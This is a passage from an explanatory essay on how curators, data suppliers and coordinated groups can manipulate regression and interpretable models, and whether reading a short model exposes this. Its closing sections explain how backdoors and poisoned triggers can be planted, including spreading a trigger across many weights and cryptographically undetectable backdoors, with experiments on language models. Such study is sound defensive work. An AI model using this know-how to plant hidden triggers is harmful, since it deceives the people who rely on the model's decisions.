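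Their tests used house values in 506 districts of Greater Boston. In one regression, which also included the crime rate, zoning for large plots appeared to raise house values. A version of the influence method that recalculates after every removal had to leave out 90% of the districts to cancel this effect, which makes the finding look extremely secure, but leaving out the right 27% was enough. Those 27% were the only districts with any such zoning, and all had very little crime. The influence method went wrong because the fitted model already matched these districts closely. Each therefore had a small residual and little influence, although the finding rested entirely on them as a group.

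*Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Freund and Hopkins, 2023) gives a fast exact method for regressions with one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a household had access to loans. The slope in such a regression is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. The best way to make a positive slope negative by leaving out $k$ records is to remove the highest outcomes from the "yes" group and the lowest from the "no" group. A computer can try every way of splitting the $k$ removals between the groups. The method confirmed that leaving out one household changes the sign in Mexico. For Bosnia, it found that leaving out 13 records was enough, one fewer than the influence method had found.

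For larger regressions, Freund and Hopkins used a commercial optimisation program, which found much smaller decisive sets than two published studies had reported. One study, on incarceration in the American South, stated that at least 19% of its 504 records would have to be removed, but removing 28 (under 6%) was enough. The other, on whether dictatorships exaggerate their economic growth, reported 5%, but 2.8% was enough. Both studies had treated the output of the influence method as a minimum, which it is not. Part of the gap may also come from the software, since Freund and Hopkins found smaller sets than the published ones even with their own version of the influence method. They could not prove a useful minimum for either study, and the optimisation program failed to do so even for artificial data with 1,000 records and only four features.

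Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made proofs possible for regressions with hundreds of coefficients. Their first algorithm, ACRE, separately bounds the sum of the records' influences and the error made by adding them up. This avoids searching through sets of records. The resulting bounds are valid for any data, but they are loose when the data contain categories such as country or region. A regression gives each category its own yes-or-no column, and leaving out the few records with a "yes" can make the coefficients impossible to determine. A second algorithm, OHARE, handles such columns separately.

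The table combines results from Freund and Hopkins and from Rubinstein and Hopkins. It lists how many records one must leave out to change the sign of the main coefficient.

| Study | Records | Coefficients | Smallest set found | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcredit, Mexico | 16,560 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Microcredit, Bosnia | 1,195 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Minimum wage and jobs | 384 pairs | 4 | 10 | 10 |
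| Incarceration | 504 | 48 | 28 | None |
| Dictatorships' growth figures | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 |
| Medicaid, health not poor | 23,361 | 18 | 149 | 40 |
| Progresa, poor, last period | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 |

For the growth figures, leaving out 0.7% or less of the records cannot reverse the result. The smallest share that can is between 0.7% and 2.8%. OHARE needs a lot of memory because it stores several tables with a row and a column for every record. The Medicaid regressions used up to about 50 gigabytes, and the practical limit was around 30,000 records.

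These proofs cover only the removal of records from the file that the auditor has, not records that the curator left out earlier. After the curator deletes (4, −6) from the six-record file, the other five lie exactly on a line with slope 1. Leaving out any three of them doesn't change the slope, so the cleaned file passes the test as well as any file of its size could. To assess a curator's choices, an auditor therefore has to run the analysis on the file as it was before the curator made them.

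### Real differences between people

A small decisive set may show only that people differ. The suburbs of Boston are unlike the city, and one household can earn far more than its neighbours. Freund and Hopkins acknowledge that a genuine effect may come from a small segment of the population. Broderick and colleagues agree that sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean the sample has a problem, and they prove that it can arise even in a very large sample with no unusual records and a correct model.

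They reply that researchers want to learn about people outside the sample. If the sign depends on 15 households, it may well differ in another region or year, even if nobody has made a mistake. They therefore advise researchers to keep the full-sample result, report its sensitivity alongside it, and be more cautious about applying it elsewhere. They also recommend checking what is special about the decisive records.

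They add that an average can hide what matters. If one plant produced a farm's entire harvest, the farmer would still have the harvest. But if microcredit made one household rich and left all the others destitute, few people would call the programme a success, even if average profit rose.

The objection is right that a small decisive set doesn't prove manipulation. It shows that someone could have chosen the result, and evidence that someone did has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of what the curator left out and why. But real differences between people are what allow a curator to change a model by leaving out records, since doing so in a uniform population would change very little.

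### Choosing features and outcomes

Leaving out a column can change a readable model as much as leaving out rows. Suppose that low income raises a borrower's risk of default by 10 percentage points and low savings raise it by 20. Low savings are found among 80% of low-income borrowers and 20% of the others. If the curator leaves out the savings column, least squares gives low income a weight of

$$10 + 20 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 22$$

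The model now has one fewer feature and is even easier to read, but more than half of its weight on income reflects savings. The original model put a low-income applicant with good savings 10 points above its lowest risk. The shorter model puts her 26 points above that same level, because the weight on income is larger and the constant is 4 points higher.

In a well-known real case, a pneumonia model gave asthma a protective effect. Hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively, and more of them survived. The model had no feature for treatment intensity, so training attributed the benefit to asthma. Nobody intended this, but a curator who wanted asthma to look harmless could have produced the same result by leaving out that feature.

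The choice of features also affects how many records must be left out to change a result. In the Boston data, Moitra and Rohatgi looked for the smallest set of districts whose removal would cancel the effect of zoning. The smallest they found was 27% of the districts when the other feature was crime, and 8% when the other features were the number of rooms and access to highways.

A curator has at least as much freedom with the outcome label. Suppose a lender offers two types of loan, one with equal payments and one with low payments in the first year.

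| Loan type | Loans | Defaults in the first year | Defaults over the whole term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | 100 | 8 | 12 |
| Low payments at first | 100 | 3 | 20 |

A points card will favour loans with low initial payments if the label is default in the first year, but will score them as risky if the label is default over the whole term. Both labels are true, and the lender has a legitimate reason to use the first-year label, since it doesn't require waiting years for the result. A reader who sees only "default" on the card cannot tell which label the lender used.

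The Bosnian microcredit trial shows how a curator can combine the choice of outcome with the choice of records. In the regressions by Broderick and colleagues, access to loans raised business profit by 37.5 dollars, just short of statistical significance, and significantly reduced spending on temptations such as alcohol, chocolate and cigarettes, by 5.8. Leaving one household out of the profit regression made the effect on profit significant, and leaving one out of the spending regression made the effect on spending insignificant. A curator could therefore report a significant effect on profit alone or on spending alone, using true records and a model with only two coefficients.

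## Data suppliers who have a stake in the model

A hospital's reported costs may determine what it gets paid, and a police district's crime records may determine where its officers patrol. Such suppliers can influence a model without breaking into any system, because providing its training data is part of their job. They do this by choosing what to report about themselves, whereas a curator does it by selecting records. If the owner publishes the model, each supplier can also work out which report would help it most.

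### Three hospitals and one payment

Suppose a health authority pays three hospitals the same amount for an operation. It sets the amount with the simplest regression, a constant fitted to the costs they report. If they report their true costs of 10, 12 and 20, least squares gives the average, 14, and the third hospital loses 6 on every operation. If the third hospital reports 38 instead, the average rises to 20, which equals its true cost.

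The hospital can calculate the 38 from the formula for changing an existing record. A supplier that changes its reported outcome by $\delta$ changes its own prediction by $h\delta$, where $h$ is the leverage of its record. To remove a residual $r$, it needs

$$\delta = \frac{r}{h}$$

The third hospital has a residual of 6 and a leverage of 1/3, so it adds 18 to its reported cost. To work this out, it has to know the published model and every hospital's features, but not the costs the others reported. In a large dataset, a hospital's leverage is small, so it has to misreport by more. Among 3,000 hospitals, this one would have to add 18,000, which somebody would notice.

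The median of the true costs is 12, and it stays at 12 when the third hospital reports 38.

| Reports | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 20 (all true) | 14 | 12 |
| 10, 12, 38 (the third exaggerates) | 20 | 12 |
| 30, 12, 20 (the first exaggerates) | 20.7 | 20 |

In the last row, the first hospital already makes a profit at 12, but if it wants as much money as possible, it can raise the median to 20. The median prevents lying only among suppliers who want a figure close to their own true value, which economists call single-peaked preferences. Such preferences are odd for a hospital that is being paid, but they suit a firm that wants about as many jobs as it has capacity for.

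With such preferences, all three hospitals have a reason to lie when the authority averages their reports. If the authority accepts only reports between 0 and 40, the third hospital reports 40 and the other two report 0 to hold the payment down. The average is then 13.3, close to the 14 that honest reports would give, although all three records are false.

### Fitting rules under which lying does not pay

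A fitting rule is strategyproof if no data supplier gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. If a supplier's loss is the distance between its prediction and its true outcome, the condition is

$$\left|\hat y_i(y_i, \tilde y_{-i}) - y_i\right| \;\le\; \left|\hat y_i(\tilde y_i, \tilde y_{-i}) - y_i\right|$$

where $y_i$ is supplier $i$'s true outcome, $\tilde y_i$ is any other report it could make, $\tilde y_{-i}$ stands for the others' reports, and $\hat y_i$ is the resulting prediction for supplier $i$. A rule is group strategyproof if no coalition can lie in a way that benefits one member without hurting another.

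In *Incentive compatible regression learning*, Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia (2010) extended the median to regression. In their basic setting, the features are public, and each supplier controls the outcome of one record and cares only about the prediction for that record. The authority neither pays suppliers for honesty nor checks their reports. They proved that minimising the sum of absolute residuals, with a fixed tie-breaking rule, is group strategyproof.

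This works because, under absolute loss, a record above the fitted line pulls it upwards with the same strength however far away it is. A supplier whose true outcome lies above the line therefore gains nothing by reporting an even higher one. It can change the fit only by reporting an outcome on or below the line, which never brings the line closer to its true outcome. Under squared loss, the pull grows with distance, so exaggeration works. In an example by Dekel and colleagues, two suppliers have true values of 2 and 0, and least squares gives both 1. The first supplier can get its true value of 2 by reporting 4. Dekel and colleagues proved that the same problem affects every convex loss that grows faster than linearly, unless the model is flexible enough to fit all the records perfectly.

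Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, showed that each supplier's prediction under any strategyproof rule has the form

$$\hat y_i = \text{median}(\tilde y_i,\, \ell_i,\, u_i)$$

where the limits $\ell_i$ and $u_i$ depend on the features and the other reports, but not on the supplier's own report. For the third hospital, the limits are 10 and 12. It can choose any payment in between, but no report gets it more than 12.

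Chen and colleagues also widened the range of known strategyproof rules. The owner may weight records differently, as long as the weights depend only on the features, and may add a convex penalty on the coefficients. LASSO's penalty is convex, so a strategyproof regression can also use few features. However, the proof requires that any mixture of two permitted models is also permitted, so the theorem does not cover points cards with whole-number points or models limited to five features.

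A resistant line also prevents suppliers from gaining by misreporting their values. It splits the records into a left and a right group by the value of their single feature, then chooses the line for which the median residual in each group is zero. Chen and colleagues extended this method to any number of features. Small changes to such rules can break the guarantee, though. Chen and colleagues found an error in Perote and Perote-Peña's 2004 proof that a wider family of rules has this guarantee. In their counterexample, a supplier with a true value of 3 reports 1.8 instead, which moves its prediction from 1 to 1.8, closer to the true value.

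The guarantee for absolute loss also fails when one supplier controls several records. Suppose one hospital has three departments with costs of 10, 20 and 20, another has two departments with costs of 10 each, and the authority pays every department the median reported cost, which is 10 if both hospitals tell the truth. If the first hospital reports 20 for all three departments, the median becomes 20, and the total gap between its payments and its true costs falls from 20 to 10. Dekel and colleagues considered a scheme that charges each supplier according to the model's error on the other suppliers' records, so that each supplier shares the authority's interest in a good overall fit. With enough data, a supplier can then gain almost nothing by lying.

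A strategyproof rule may still be easy to poison. In the earlier regression with five records on a line of slope 1, absolute loss keeps the slope at 1 whatever the outcome of a sixth record at $x = 4$. But if the sixth record is at $x = 7$, the fitted line always passes through it. An honest supplier of that record gets a perfect prediction, so they have no reason to lie. A manipulator who wants to spoil everyone else's predictions can tilt the line as much as they like.

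### The accuracy given up

A rule that ignores all reports is strategyproof but useless, so accuracy matters too. At the hospitals' true costs, the average has a total squared error of 56 and the median has 68, or 21% more. Chen and colleagues proved that for some sets of features, no strategyproof rule can guarantee less than twice the squared error of least squares. Their best guarantee for absolute loss was $n$ times the minimum, where $n$ is the number of records, which is too weak to be useful.

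Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, found the exact answer. For a model with $d$ coefficients, counting the constant, the best possible guarantee is $d + 1$ times the squared error of least squares, and minimising

$$\sum_i \sqrt{h_i}\; |r_i|$$

achieves it, where $h_i$ is the leverage of record $i$ and $r_i$ its residual. Their proof splits the residuals of any linear model into a part that no choice of coefficients can change, which equals the least-squares residuals, and a part that the coefficients determine. The length of the second part is at most the weighted sum above. The rule makes this sum no larger than it is for least squares, where it is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the residuals, because the leverages add up to $d$. Squaring and adding the two parts gives $1 + d$. (Huang and colleagues credit ChatGPT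 with deriving this guarantee, for a rule they had proposed themselves.)

A model with five features and a constant could thus have up to seven times the squared error of least squares. This is the worst case over all possible outcomes. The increase may be much smaller on ordinary data, as it was for the hospitals, where the worst case would be double.

A lottery can lower the worst case. For a single payment, the authority could use the average with probability 1/2 and otherwise pick one hospital's report at random, which guarantees an expected squared error of 1.5 times the minimum. The payment's expected distance from the third hospital's true cost is 6 whether that hospital is honest or reports 38. But if the hospital cares about the square of the distance, it gains by reporting 24.5. Huang and colleagues proved that when suppliers care about squared distance, no lottery can improve on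 $d + 1$.

There is some evidence that people respond to these incentives. In a 2015 laboratory study cited by Huang and colleagues, participants misreported more under least squares than under a strategyproof resistant line. Dekel and colleagues describe a real-world example from the fashion chain Zara, which used regression to forecast each shop's demand from past sales and the managers' requests. Managers often asked for more than they needed when they expected a popular item to run short. However, those requests were inputs to the forecast, while the theory concerns the outcomes the model is fitted to.

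### Changing features after seeing the model

Strategic classification is the study of evasion by people who know the model. The name comes from *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. They describe a game in which the Jury announces a classifier and the Contestant then changes her features, at a cost, to get a better result. The Jury therefore has to choose a classifier that works well on the features people will have after reacting to it.

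On the lender's points card, for example, an applicant with a missed payment, a good income and savings of 4,000 scores 3 points and is refused. If a relative lends her 1,100 for a week, the card deducts 2 points for savings above 5,000 and she gets the loan. A lender that expects applicants to add up to 1,100 could raise the threshold to 6,100, but honest savers with 5,500 would no longer get the deduction. For general costs of changing features, finding even a nearly optimal classifier is NP-hard, including when the lender knows the right decision for every applicant.

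Strategyproof regression makes nearly the opposite assumptions, since its features are public and suppliers may lie about the outcomes used for training. The two settings are connected when a model is retrained.

Suppose a lender lends to everybody but charges less to people with savings above 5,000. Of 100 savers, 5 default, and of 200 others, 60 default. Now 50 of the others borrow enough to pass as savers, and 15 of them default, the same 30% rate as before.

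| | Real savings | After 50 people borrow savings |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate, savings above 5,000 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 20 of 150 (13.3%) |
| Default rate, savings of 5,000 or less | 60 of 200 (30%) | 45 of 150 (30%) |
| Difference | 25 points | 16.7 points |

When the lender retrains, savings count for less, and real savers pay more. Every label in the file is correct, and none of the 50 borrowers was trying to change the model. The retrained model changes what is worth faking, so the next file will also be different. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case of performative prediction, the study of models that affect the data they predict.

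### Coordinated suppliers

A single supplier has little influence on a model fitted to thousands of records, but a large group can act together. Hardt and colleagues formalised this in 2023 as algorithmic collective action, in which users coordinate their data to steer a model towards a shared aim. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on data strikes, in which users withhold their data to pressure a platform.

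Data suppliers who manipulate a model may have a legitimate aim. Suppose a delivery platform fits a decision tree to predict whether couriers will accept an offer, and pays the lowest amount the tree predicts they will accept. One leaf covers short night trips for 5 euros. Couriers accepted 180 of 300 such offers, so the tree predicts acceptance and the platform keeps offering 5 euros. If couriers agree to decline 40 of the offers they would have accepted, the leaf has 140 acceptances and 160 refusals. The tree then predicts refusal, and the platform has to offer more.

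All 300 records are true, because the couriers did decline. In the two-level problem, though, the group chooses data to obtain the model it wants, as a fraud ring would, and a statistical test cannot distinguish the two. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) presents such action as a complement to regulation and to companies' own design choices. The platform's customers might disagree if delivery prices rose. A group strategyproof rule would not resolve that disagreement either, because it removes the influence of coalitions whatever their aims.

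Collectives also face practical difficulties. Couriers who decline a trip lose the pay for it, while those who stay out of the agreement also get the higher pay. Collectives can also interfere with each other. In experiments on text classification and recommendations, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) found cases in which a collective's success rate fell from almost 100% when it acted alone to about 25% when a second one was active.

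### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the US public health insurance mainly for people over 65, pays private insurers to cover about half of its members under Medicare Advantage. Insurers would avoid sick people if they received the same amount for everybody, so Medicare adjusts the payment using a regression that adds an amount for each of a patient's recorded diagnoses. The insurers report the diagnoses, and the formula is public.

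In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2020) estimated that people with private Medicare plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses do not affect most payments to doctors. The effect was larger when insurers and doctors were more closely integrated. Some of the extra diagnoses may be false, but others may be real conditions that a doctor in traditional Medicare would have had no reason to record.

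The latest official estimate comes from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will spend 14% more on these members in 2026 than it would have spent on them in traditional Medicare, a difference of 76 billion dollars. Most of this is not due to coding. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage overpayments persist despite new efforts curb costs* attributes about 11 percentage points to favourable selection, meaning that members cost less than their risk scores predict even without additional coding, and about 4 points to coding. (The parts add up to slightly more than 14, presumably because of rounding.)

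The size of the coding effect is in dispute. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis in which leaders of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) put the effect at only 1.5% to 2%. The group has an obvious interest in a low figure, but the analysis comes from CMS, which runs the programme and pays the insurers. MedPAC itself says that the available data often make it impossible to separate all the causes.

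The manipulation here affects the formula's inputs much more than its training data. CMS has historically fitted the formula to diagnoses and spending in traditional Medicare, so additional diagnoses from private insurers raise their payments without changing the weights. If a diagnosis adds 3,000 dollars a year to the payment for each patient, an insurer that records it for 50 more people whose mild form costs nothing extra to treat receives an additional 150,000 dollars a year.

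Fitting the formula to the private insurers' own records would correct the total. But if they all coded in this way, the weight would fall to 2,000 dollars, because the costs of 100 patients would be spread over 150 recorded ones. An insurer that coded honestly, recording only the serious cases, would then lose money because it would get 2,000 dollars for each patient who cost 3,000.

Strategyproof regression offers little help here, because insurers generally want higher payments, whatever their true costs. In UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015), Geruso proposed a more direct remedy, giving less weight to the diagnoses that are easiest to manipulate. That makes the formula less accurate for patients who really have those conditions. A revised formula, V28, seems to have reduced the effect of coding since 2024, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

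### Crime records and predictive policing

Police officers also create records that others use to judge them. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) describes how New York's CompStat programme put commanders under pressure to show falling crime. In a survey, more than a hundred retired captains and higher-ranking officers said that this pressure had led some supervisors and commanders to manipulate the statistics. Some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, and some officers planted drugs or falsified records to meet quotas for arrests and summonses. An independent audit commissioned by the police department later confirmed that officers had downgraded reported crimes.

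These practices distort a model in opposite directions. If two districts each have 100 serious assaults but one records 30 of them as minor, a model based on serious assaults will send too few patrols to that district. False arrests make a district look more dangerous than it is, so the model sends more patrols, which find and record more offences. In both cases, the officers were trying to improve their statistics, and any effect on a predictive model was a by-product.

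Richardson and colleagues examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, biased or illegal practices. In nine of them, police data from the period of misconduct were available to train or otherwise inform the system. The data could therefore have affected the predictions, but they did not measure how much any prediction changed. In Chicago, they found strong evidence that a system had used such data. In Los Angeles, the police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. The department was already working with the company PredPol when this came to light in 2015, but Richardson and colleagues found no evidence to confirm whether the system had used those records.

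Where a system did use them, they could affect both the training data and the inputs, because a model that predicts where crime will happen typically learns from past crime records and bases its forecasts on the most recent ones. PredPol said it used only the type, place and time of each crime, and left out drug offences and traffic citations to avoid officers' bias. Richardson and colleagues reply that officers also use discretion in deciding what counts as a crime and how to record it. The Los Angeles assaults are an example, since the error was in the type of crime, one of the three facts PredPol used.

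Court-ordered police reforms usually aim to change how officers behave in future. Richardson and colleagues note that once a department has met the requirements, it has little or no obligation to deal with its earlier records, so a model trained years later can still learn from them.

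## Whether reading the model reveals the manipulation

All the manipulations described so far can leave a model short enough to read. Reading it protects people only if the reader sees the whole rule, the harmful part looks wrong, the reader knows from some source other than the training data roughly what a correct rule looks like, and the reader then acts on the problem.

### The case for reading

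The best-known case for interpretable models is Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Rudin argues that such models usually lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful features, and that they help people find mistakes in the data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from free-text trouble tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records for cables that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The significant gains came from interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about their origin, and then reprocessing the data.

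Rudin also cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She argues that nobody could have missed this with an interpretable model.

Her argument is mostly about honest mistakes, but it also applies to poisoning. Someone who poisons a large neural network can hide the effect among millions of weights. On a points card with five rows, the effect has to appear in one of those rows, where a loan officer, a regulator and a refused applicant can all see it without access to the training data or a reason to suspect anybody. An explanation added to a black box gives weaker protection, because it is a second model that only approximates the first. If the two agree on 90% of inputs, the inputs that trigger a backdoor could easily be among the other 10%.

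The reader of a short tree, rule list or points card sees the whole rule. This is doubtful for concept-based and prototype models, because the data also determine what the words and pictures refer to. The other three conditions are harder to meet.

### What the doctors already knew

The standard example of a reader catching a bad rule is the pneumonia model mentioned earlier, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in 2015. Because the model was additive, doctors could see the contribution of asthma on its own, and they traced its apparent protective effect to the intensive treatment that asthma patients received. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed intensive care might have withheld that care from asthma patients, who had been surviving because of it.

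The doctors knew before they read the model that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. They also knew how hospitals treat these patients, so they could explain the strange result as well as reject it. If the feature had been an unfamiliar blood test, a negative contribution would have looked like a discovery.

The error was also accidental, whereas a manipulator can consider what readers know and choose a change they have no reason to question. Reading the model exposed accidental errors such as the asthma effect and the grid data, but it would probably expose deliberate ones less often.

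The hospital's age curve from earlier shows how much manipulation a knowledgeable reader can miss. Ten false deaths raised the predicted risk at 65–74 from 20% to 47%, above the 40% for patients of 75 and over. Anybody who knows that the risk of death rises with age would ask why. Six false deaths raise it to 38%, and the curve still climbs with age. The reader's knowledge limits how far the manipulator can raise the predicted risk without being noticed, but six false deaths still nearly double it.

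Owners can also build such knowledge into the training, for example by requiring predictions to rise with a given feature, as in models Rudin mentions. With that constraint and ten false deaths, training can't give the older patients a lower risk than the younger ones, so it merges the two age bands and predicts 44% for both. This slightly reduces the error at 65–74, but the prediction for patients of 75 and over is now too high as well, and the dip that would have alerted a reader has disappeared.

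Even a reader who spots an error may not know how to repair it. The doctors could tell that asthma should not lower the risk, but not how much it should raise it, because the records could not show what would have happened to these patients with ordinary care.

### People who used a flawed model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments that tested whether people notice a clear model's mistakes. The 3,800 participants were recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a linear regression. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model also had either two features or eight. The predictions were almost always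 the same for everyone, so only the presentation differed.

The two-feature model was

$$\text{price} = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The formula works reasonably well for most apartments, but it values a third bathroom as much as the first, even if there is only one bedroom. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the formula prices at $1,516,000, compared with $816,000 if it had one bathroom.

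The question was how far participants would move away from this unreasonably high price.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
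| 4, no warning | 397 | Two features only | Smaller corrections |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message that the apartment was unusual | No significant difference |

In the first two experiments, the people who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but seeing the formula made people worse at correcting the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. The fourth experiment supports this, because a simple warning increased people's corrections and removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

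The researchers acknowledge that they tested one type of model, on one task, with laypeople, and that experts or users of trees and rule lists might behave differently. Their participants also judged apartments one at a time, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula. The researchers, who did look for faults, saw that the model would overprice extra bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. They remark that this would have been harder with a black box. Reading the model thus revealed the flaw to people who were looking for one, but a loan officer who applies a points card to one applicant after another is more like the participants.

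The experiments also show why it is hard to get people to act on their doubts about a model. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average if they had followed the model instead of adjusting its predictions. A manager who knows this has good reason to discourage adjustments, including the rare ones that would correct a poisoned rule.

### Rules that look equally plausible

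When several models fit the data almost equally well, a harmful rule may not look odd. In the earlier example with 100 loan applicants, three false labels replaced a tree that split on income with one that split on postcode. Many readers would object to lending by postcode, but suppose the second feature had been savings, with the same counts. The tree trained on the true labels would approve people with high incomes, the altered tree would approve people with high savings, and both rules would look prudent. The altered tree would refuse the 19 applicants with high incomes and low savings, 10 of whom in fact repaid. A reader could not tell from the altered tree that it should have split on income.

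Correlated features make such substitutions easier, as in linear models, because the manipulator only has to change which feature fits the data better among the people for whom the two disagree.

Rudin uses the Rashomon effect to argue for interpretable models, because if many different models fit well, some of them are probably simple. She accepts that a small change in the data may then produce a completely different but equally accurate model. She does not think this is necessarily bad, since experts get more freedom to choose a model that makes sense to them. Their choice protects against rules they can recognise as wrong, but not against an altered rule that they find as acceptable as the original. When there are around a trillion good trees, as in the reoffending data mentioned earlier, there will be many such rules.

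A short tree also contains very little evidence about the records behind it. In work on privacy, Hsu and colleagues prove that the information a tree carries about its training data grows at most in proportion to the number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. With 20 yes-or-no features and three leaves, there are 20 choices for the top question, two places for the second question, 19 choices for that question, and eight ways to label the leaves, which makes 6,080 trees. Learning which one the training returned gives a reader less than 13 bits of information, while the labels of 10,000 loans can hold 10,000 bits. An enormous number of different files, some honest and some not, must therefore lead to the same tree.

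Once somebody has found a fault, however, having many good models is useful. Hsu and colleagues propose that the owner avoid retraining by switching to another near-optimal model that behaves differently on the affected cases. The replacement has to differ substantially, because on any set of attacked cases, the accuracy of two models can differ by at most the share of those cases on which they disagree. In tests on sparse trees, the trees that disagreed most with the attacked one were the most robust to the attack.

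Those tests altered the inputs but not the training data. The remedy is weaker against poisoned data, because the false records also affect which trees count as near-optimal and how they rank. With the three false labels in the file, the savings tree fits slightly better than the income tree. An owner who distrusts the savings tree can still switch to the income tree, but needs a reason other than the data. Publishing many of these trees so that outsiders can compare them can also expose the training records. When Hsu and colleagues gave a reconstruction attack a larger and more varied set of trees, it recovered those records more accurately, and a manipulator could use that information too.

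### Backdoors in a points card

A backdoor needs a trigger, and a very short model has few places to put one. Suppose a broker gives favoured clients an unusual loan purpose, such as "boat repair", and supplies false records in which borrowers with that purpose never default. If loan purpose is among the features, the model may learn to treat "boat repair" as a sign of low risk.

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, gives the answer for linear regression. Treat the trigger as an extra column $t$, which is 1 for records that carry it and 0 for all others. Fit the model without this column first, and call the residuals $e$. Once the column is included, its coefficient is

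$$\beta_t = \frac{t'e}{t'Mt}$$

where $M$ removes whatever part of $t$ the other features can predict. If 30% of other borrowers default, no borrower with the trigger does, and the other features do not help to predict the trigger, the coefficient is −0.3. It is −0.3 whether the file contains ten such records or 1,000. Making the trigger rare therefore doesn't make its weight any smaller.

A penalty on complexity changes this. In Rudin's example, each additional term has to reduce the error by at least 1%. In a file of 10,000 loans, a rule for "boat repair" would then have to correct the predictions for about 100 records before training would include it. A manipulator therefore has to control at least about that many records to add the rule, and anyone who reads the model can then see it.

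Granziol tested the formula on images of handwritten digits. A tenth of the images had a small square, the trigger, in one corner and were labeled 0. The weights predicted by the formula matched those of a retrained model almost perfectly. The poisoning had changed the weights mainly where the square was, so the trigger was visible in a picture of the weights.

Nonlinear models can behave differently. Granziol measures how sharply a model's output responds to small changes in a triggered input, and finds that this sensitivity $\Lambda$ is tied to the backdoor's effect on the output, $\Delta f$:

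$$\Lambda = R\,(\Delta f)^2$$

In a linear model, $R$ is a constant of moderate size, so a stronger backdoor always leaves a stronger trace. In some nonlinear models, $R$ falls towards zero when the triggered input closely resembles the poisoned training records, so an effective backdoor leaves almost no trace of this kind. Even in a linear model, the trace is detectable only if it is large enough to distinguish from the clean model's own sensitivity.

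A backdoor is also harder to spot in the weights if its trigger involves many features. Suppose the backdoor has to shift a score by 3. If the trigger is a single yes-or-no feature, that feature needs a weight of 3. With 100 features, each needs a weight of only 0.03, which nobody would notice among the thousands of word weights in a spam filter. The 20-concept triggers described earlier for concept bottleneck models are spread out in a similar way. A trigger can't be spread this thinly across a card with five rows and whole-number points. The protection comes from having few, coarse weights, so a model that is merely linear may not have it.

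### Backdoors that nobody can find

Cryptographers have proved that backdoors in some other models can be practically impossible to detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and then sells applicants advice on which tiny changes to their details, such as altering the last digits of the loan amount, will guarantee approval.

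"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a company hired to train a model can hide a backdoor in it. In the paper's strongest result, the company uses the agreed training data and algorithm and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The algorithm, random Fourier features, replaces the original features with many random combinations of them before fitting a linear model. Under a cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with full access to the model and the training data.

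This result does not carry over to a short tree. A model built on random combinations of features is unreadable even without a backdoor, and an algorithm that searches for the provably best tree uses no random numbers that the trainer could tamper with, except perhaps to break ties. The proof also assumes a dishonest trainer rather than a dishonest data supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in their sense, since known statistical tests can detect traces of the poisoning.

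Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attacks in which the trigger rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned records. The training algorithm has to learn the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn it too. For the same reason, the attacker can't plant a rule this way if it is too hard to learn from examples. Experiments on four language models agreed with the proof. But the defender needs representative examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and usually has none until somebody has seen it at work. The proof concerns recovering the trigger rule and does not help anyone discover that a backdoor exists. If the model is a points card, a defender can recover the rule by reading the card.

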